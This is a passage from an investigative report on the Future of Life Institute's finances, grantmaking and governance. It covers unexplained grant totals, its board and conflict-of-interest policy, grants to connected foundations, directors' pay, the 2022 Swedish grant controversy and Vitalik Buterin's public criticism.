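Schedule I accounts for part of the difference. Grantable counts twelve US grants worth $6.3 million on the 2024 return. The largest, $2,470,096, went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war. If the first three received their full published amounts through this grant, $1.78 million was left for the Collective Intelligence Project and the nuclear research. CAF America, another charity that passes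 money on to other organizations, received $619,861 for the nuclear research. The 2022 nuclear war program may therefore have received as much as $2.4 million, a third of FLI's audited grants for 2024.

Other recipients on the return are missing from FLI's 2024 list altogether:

- Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for CHAI: $365,000
- Foresight Institute, for a course and tools for imagining future worlds: $247,000
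- Wise Ancestors, a related organization: about $169,000
- Longview Philanthropy USA, for work on collective action problems: $100,000

FLI did not include the CHAI grant among the six it highlighted, although it is larger than four of them. FLI may have left it out because it had listed a grant for the same collaboration a year earlier.

The 2023 totals, $8.6 million on the list and $9.2 million in the audit, are close only by coincidence. Nearly all the audited money went to related organizations, and the listed grants probably came from a donor-advised fund. Lightcone's own grants are recorded in Lightcone's accounts, so they cannot explain a gap in FLI's.

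Subtracting the nuclear research and the four unlisted grants still leaves about $12.5 million, almost all of it from 2025. CARMA, HITRECORD and FLI's research fellowships must account for some of this. The fellowships probably account for little, since FLI named only four new technical fellows in 2023 and four more in 2024. ProPublica has FLI's returns only up to 2024, so there is no Schedule I to consult for 2025.

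A large grant to a related organization is possible but not very likely, because US accounting rules require charities to disclose significant dealings with related organizations, and the 2025 audit lists only the money from Lightcone, shared costs and payments to directors. FLI could instead have made large grants that it chose not to highlight. It could also have moved money into a donor-advised fund, and then even the 2025 return would not name the final recipients.

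## Who decides, and under what rules

The people who run FLI's grant programs are easy to identify, but FLI has said little about who gives a grant its final approval.

### Staff, reviewers and approval

Andrea Berman, the Grants Manager, plans and runs the grant programs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Berman*. She previously led grantmaking at family, community and private foundations. In 2021, she and Daniel Filan, as FLI's grants team, joined Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast to announce the $25 million program.

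In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page listed seven people under "Operations & Grants". They included Ben Eisenpress, the Director of Operations; Ines Lee, the Impact Evaluator; and Berman. Nobody had the title of director of grants.

The ideas behind a call can come from other parts of FLI. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures program, launched the 2024 call on power concentration on an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*. She argued that AI could concentrate power without becoming superintelligent, and that the danger came from large general-purpose models built by a handful of companies. She doubted that open source was enough, a doubt also expressed in the published call, and described presenting it as the solution as "power washing". She wanted practical ideas that could start small and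 grow.

FLI also employs people who work with some of the groups its 2025 calls were meant to reach. Wes McEnany works on labor outreach, and Brian Boyd, in Javorsky's program, is the liaison to US faith communities. It would make sense for FLI to consult them about grants to unions and churches, though their titles do not include grantmaking.

Outside experts review proposals, and a panel ranked those in the 2024 call, but the rankings are only advisory. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes FLI's internal process in more detail. Staff first vet the proposal. If FLI intends to make a grant, it tells the applicant and then investigates them further. If all goes well, it sends a binding agreement and then pays the grant.

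FLI did not say who makes the decision. In the case that prompted the statement, Tegmark signed the letter promising the money, and FLI's lawyers later said that "FLI and its Board" had decided not to pay. The board can therefore intervene in a single $100,000 grant, though it probably does not vote on every $15,000 research award.

### Five directors and several boards

FLI's directors are Tegmark, who chairs the board, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna. All five are founders. ProPublica lists the same five directors on FLI's first tax return, for 2014, and no other director on any return up to 2024.

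Aguirre is now president and CEO, and probably replaced Tegmark as president in mid-2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), released in May, Tegmark signed as president and Aguirre as executive director. FLI's auditors still called Aguirre executive director on June 16, and the July staff page gives his new title. But the change could have come earlier, because the annual report may use the titles from the year it covers.

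Four of the five directors, all except Krakovna, made up the entire board of the Lightcone Foundation in 2022, according to its tax return on Siviq. Tegmark was president there too. He, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark each reported working one hour a week for Lightcone and 39 hours for related organizations. Tallinn reported six minutes a week for Lightcone and six for related organizations. Lightcone counted only one of the four as independent, presumably Tallinn, since FLI paid the other three that year. It also disclosed a family relationship between Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark.

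The overlap extended to FLF. Lightcone reported that most of its directors also sat on FLF's board and made up a majority there. So when FLI funded the two foundations in 2022, much the same people were giving and receiving the money.

Lightcone's board may have changed since then. The Future of Life Institute's audit for 2025 confirms only Aguirre's seat. He also sat on the boards of FLF, Wise Ancestors, the Windfall Trust and three other organizations with "Future of Life" in their names. The groups also share costs. At the end of 2025, FLF owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other expenses, while FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consulting fees.

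### The conflict-of-interest policy

The Future of Life Institute's board adopted its current *Conflict of Interest Policy* on February 24, 2024. Under the policy, a potential conflict exists when a personal interest or a duty to another organization might influence someone's judgment, or appears to. It becomes an actual conflict when the interest is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect the person to decide independently.

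A director with a potential conflict must tell the board and supply the relevant facts. If the director says nothing, a colleague who knows about it should raise it. The director may comment on whether a conflict exists but must leave before the others discuss the question and vote. If they find a conflict, the director must also leave before they decide on the transaction. They must consider whether the transaction benefits FLI, whether it is fair, and whether FLI could get better terms with reasonable effort. The minutes must record who was present, what alternatives they discussed and how they voted, but the policy does not require FLI to publish them.

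When FLI develops a project with another organization, a director's position at that organization does not by itself create a conflict of interest. FLI must still assess the partnership under a separate policy on "cooperatively-developed projects". Without an exemption like this, FLI's directors would often have to leave meetings about organizations they also direct.

FLI's conflict-of-interest rules are weaker for staff. FLI recognizes that staff can have conflicts, but only directors, officers and committee members must disclose them and leave the room. Those three groups must also declare their outside positions every year. FLI gives other employees only a general instruction to act in its interest and not for friends, relatives or outside causes.

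### Grants to connected organizations

FLI has made several grants that would raise questions under this policy, although it paid most of the money before the board adopted the policy. The amounts below come from Kindora's copy of FLI's tax filings, with dates corrected from other records where possible.

| Recipient | Connection to FLI | Known grants from FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | Four shared directors in 2022 | $169.1 million, 2022–2023 |
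| Future of Life Foundation | Overlapping board | $25.0 million, 2022 |
| Improve the News Foundation | Tegmark is founder and president | $8.3 million, probably 2021–2023 |
| Wise Ancestors | Aguirre on its board by 2025 | $169,000 in 2024, plus an earlier $1.1 million to another group to launch its platform |
| CARMA | Founder Richard Mallah works for FLI | Unknown amount, 2025 |

Improve the News is the clearest case involving one director. The Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* names Tegmark as a founder, and Improve the News' *Max Tegmark* describes him as president of both organizations. A president has a duty to the organization he leads, so under the current policy Tegmark would have to disclose his position and normally not take part in the vote. FLI might decide differently if it treated the work as a joint project.

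FLI's policy lists transactions with an organization that employs an "interested person" as a typical source of conflict. In CARMA's case, that person would be Mallah, FLI's Principal AI Safety Strategist. Because he is a staff member rather than a director, the policy does not specify what he should have done. A sensible grants department would have kept him out of the decision, and FLI may well have done so.

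Asking conflicted directors to leave would hardly work for Lightcone. If everyone on Lightcone's 2022 board had left FLI's meeting, only Krakovna would have remained to vote.

Since then, most of the money has gone from Lightcone to FLI, so the conflict of interest is now on Lightcone's board. Aguirre helps direct Lightcone, which supplies almost all of FLI's income, and FLI pays him. Lightcone has its own conflict policy, and its board reported finding no conflicts in 2022. ProPublica's summary of FLI's 2022 return lists "conflict of interest transactions" without describing them.

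Related charities often share directors, and none of these grants is evidence that anyone profited improperly. But FLI has no director from outside the founding group to review the grants independently.

### Payments to directors

Directors' pay raises a more personal conflict of interest. FLI paid its directors nothing before 2021. In 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. Related organizations then took over Tegmark's pay, which was $409,755 in 2023 and $457,840 in 2024. FLI's policy allows another organization to set a shared employee's pay if FLI's board finds that the other organization has proper procedures for keeping pay reasonable.

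According to its audit, the Future of Life Institute paid one director $470,826 in payroll and one director $333,185 in consulting fees in 2025, both for "various services". The auditors did not name them. The payroll figure is almost certainly Aguirre's, since he received $474,839 in 2024. The consultant may be Tegmark, the only other director with recent payments on that scale.

Anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI must stay out of the board's decisions on pay. The other members must compare the proposed amount with pay at similar organizations and record their reasons. If Tegmark was the consultant, neither he nor Aguirre could properly have voted on the fee, and Chita-Tegmark would have had a conflict of interest as his relative. That would have left the decision to Tallinn and Krakovna, who had worked with Tegmark for more than a decade.

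### The Swedish grant

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also bars funding for anyone who engages in or incites violence, and it requires grantees to work "peacefully and lawfully". The requirement to work lawfully matters for the protest groups it funds, because it appears to exclude even peaceful civil disobedience. FLI can apply these rules only if it knows whom it is funding, and in 2022 it promised money to a group it had badly misjudged.

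That August, Tegmark signed a letter telling Markus Andersson, editor-in-chief of the Swedish far-right website Nya Dagbladet, that FLI had approved $100,000 for a foundation Andersson was setting up and would pay once it was registered. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organization and news outlet, found that Andersson had cited the promise when county officials doubted that the foundation could survive on its roughly $9,500. The officials would not count money not yet received, but they registered the foundation on October 20.

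By then the foundation had met FLI's condition for payment. FLI says it told the foundation in November that there would be no grant, after further checks found that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. The site had also published an editorial casting doubt on the Holocaust, and one of its editors had urged readers to vote for the violent neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

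Expo contacted Tegmark in mid-December. He replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia" and stopped answering after Expo showed him the letter. FLI later explained that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote. Aguirre confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and referred other questions to Tegmark. A law firm then took over the correspondence.

After Expo published its article on January 13, 2023, critics pointed out that Tegmark's denial contradicted his own letter. They also asked why FLI had considered the proposal, and whether his brother Per Shapiro, a journalist who had written for Nya Dagbladet, was involved. After FLI gave a fuller explanation, some critics softened and accepted that it had made a careless mistake.

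In its January 18 explanation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said the letter was a non-binding statement of intent, and that "our vetting was insufficient but our due diligence process succeeded". It had believed Nya Dagbladet was a right-of-center, anti-establishment newspaper. Tegmark told VICE World News that people accused others of extremism so freely that FLI had learned to question such labels. He also said the grant would not have funded his brother, who wrote for the site without pay.

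FLI stopped the grant before paying anything. The only sources for this timing are FLI and its lawyers, but nothing in the reporting contradicts them. FLI's main failure was promising the money before it finished its checks, which gave Andersson a signed letter he could use with the authorities. FLI said it would in future examine the people and history of unfamiliar organizations before taking a proposal further, which should catch such cases earlier.

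FLI's answer about Shapiro was less complete. FLI denied that he would have gained financially, but did not address whether Tegmark should have handled a proposal from a site that published his brother's work. The 2024 policy would probably require Tegmark to disclose the connection, because it counts even the appearance of a competing interest as a potential conflict.

### Buterin's criticism

On March 13, 2026, Vitalik Buterin publicly said that he had no part in FLI's policy campaigns and did not endorse all of its positions. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he was responding to posts linking him to the campaigns.

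According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*, FLI originally showed Buterin a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as peace and "pro-epistemics", which means helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. Buterin expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million from the SHIB tokens he gave it, far less than it did. He thought FLI had since turned to cultural and political campaigning.

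He feared that large, well-funded political campaigns could produce solutions that were authoritarian and fragile. One example was FLI's effort to make AI models and DNA synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. He argued that people can get around such safeguards, and that a movement that relied on them might next try to ban open-source AI, then help one trusted company dominate everyone else. But he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports, for trying to unite people around keeping humans in charge.

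In the post covered by CryptoPotato, Buterin wrote that FLI defended itself by saying that artificial general intelligence had become a more pressing concern since 2021 and that FLI needed to counter the AI companies' lobbying money.

FLI's grant record supports part of Buterin's complaint. The 2025 open call paid for organizing and public campaigns, including one for a moratorium on AI scaling. But FLI also kept to part of the original plan. It funded research on nuclear war, and it gave Improve the News grants for "truth-finding tools" and a better "informational ecosystem", which closely fit the promise about epistemics.

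Because Buterin had attached no conditions to his gift, the directors of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could change the plan without his consent. FLI says he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making", and his public complaint makes that easier to believe, because a donor with real influence would probably have used it privately first. In 2023 Tegmark told VICE that Elon Musk also played no role in grant decisions, although Musk was one of FLI's outside advisers.

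Tallinn is the exception, as both a past donor and a director. FLI says he has one vote of five and follows the same conflict policy as everyone else. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI says Buterin's gift "guarantees our independence". The gift also means that only the directors can hold the institute to the plan it showed him.

The directors could still attach their own conditions when they passed the money on. Lightcone recorded all its net assets at the end of 2022 as donor-restricted. Every contribution it received that year came from related organizations, so the restriction must have come from them, not from Buterin. FLI, by far the largest contributor, presumably wanted to reserve the money for FLF's mission. Four of FLI's directors were then responsible for following that restriction at Lightcone.
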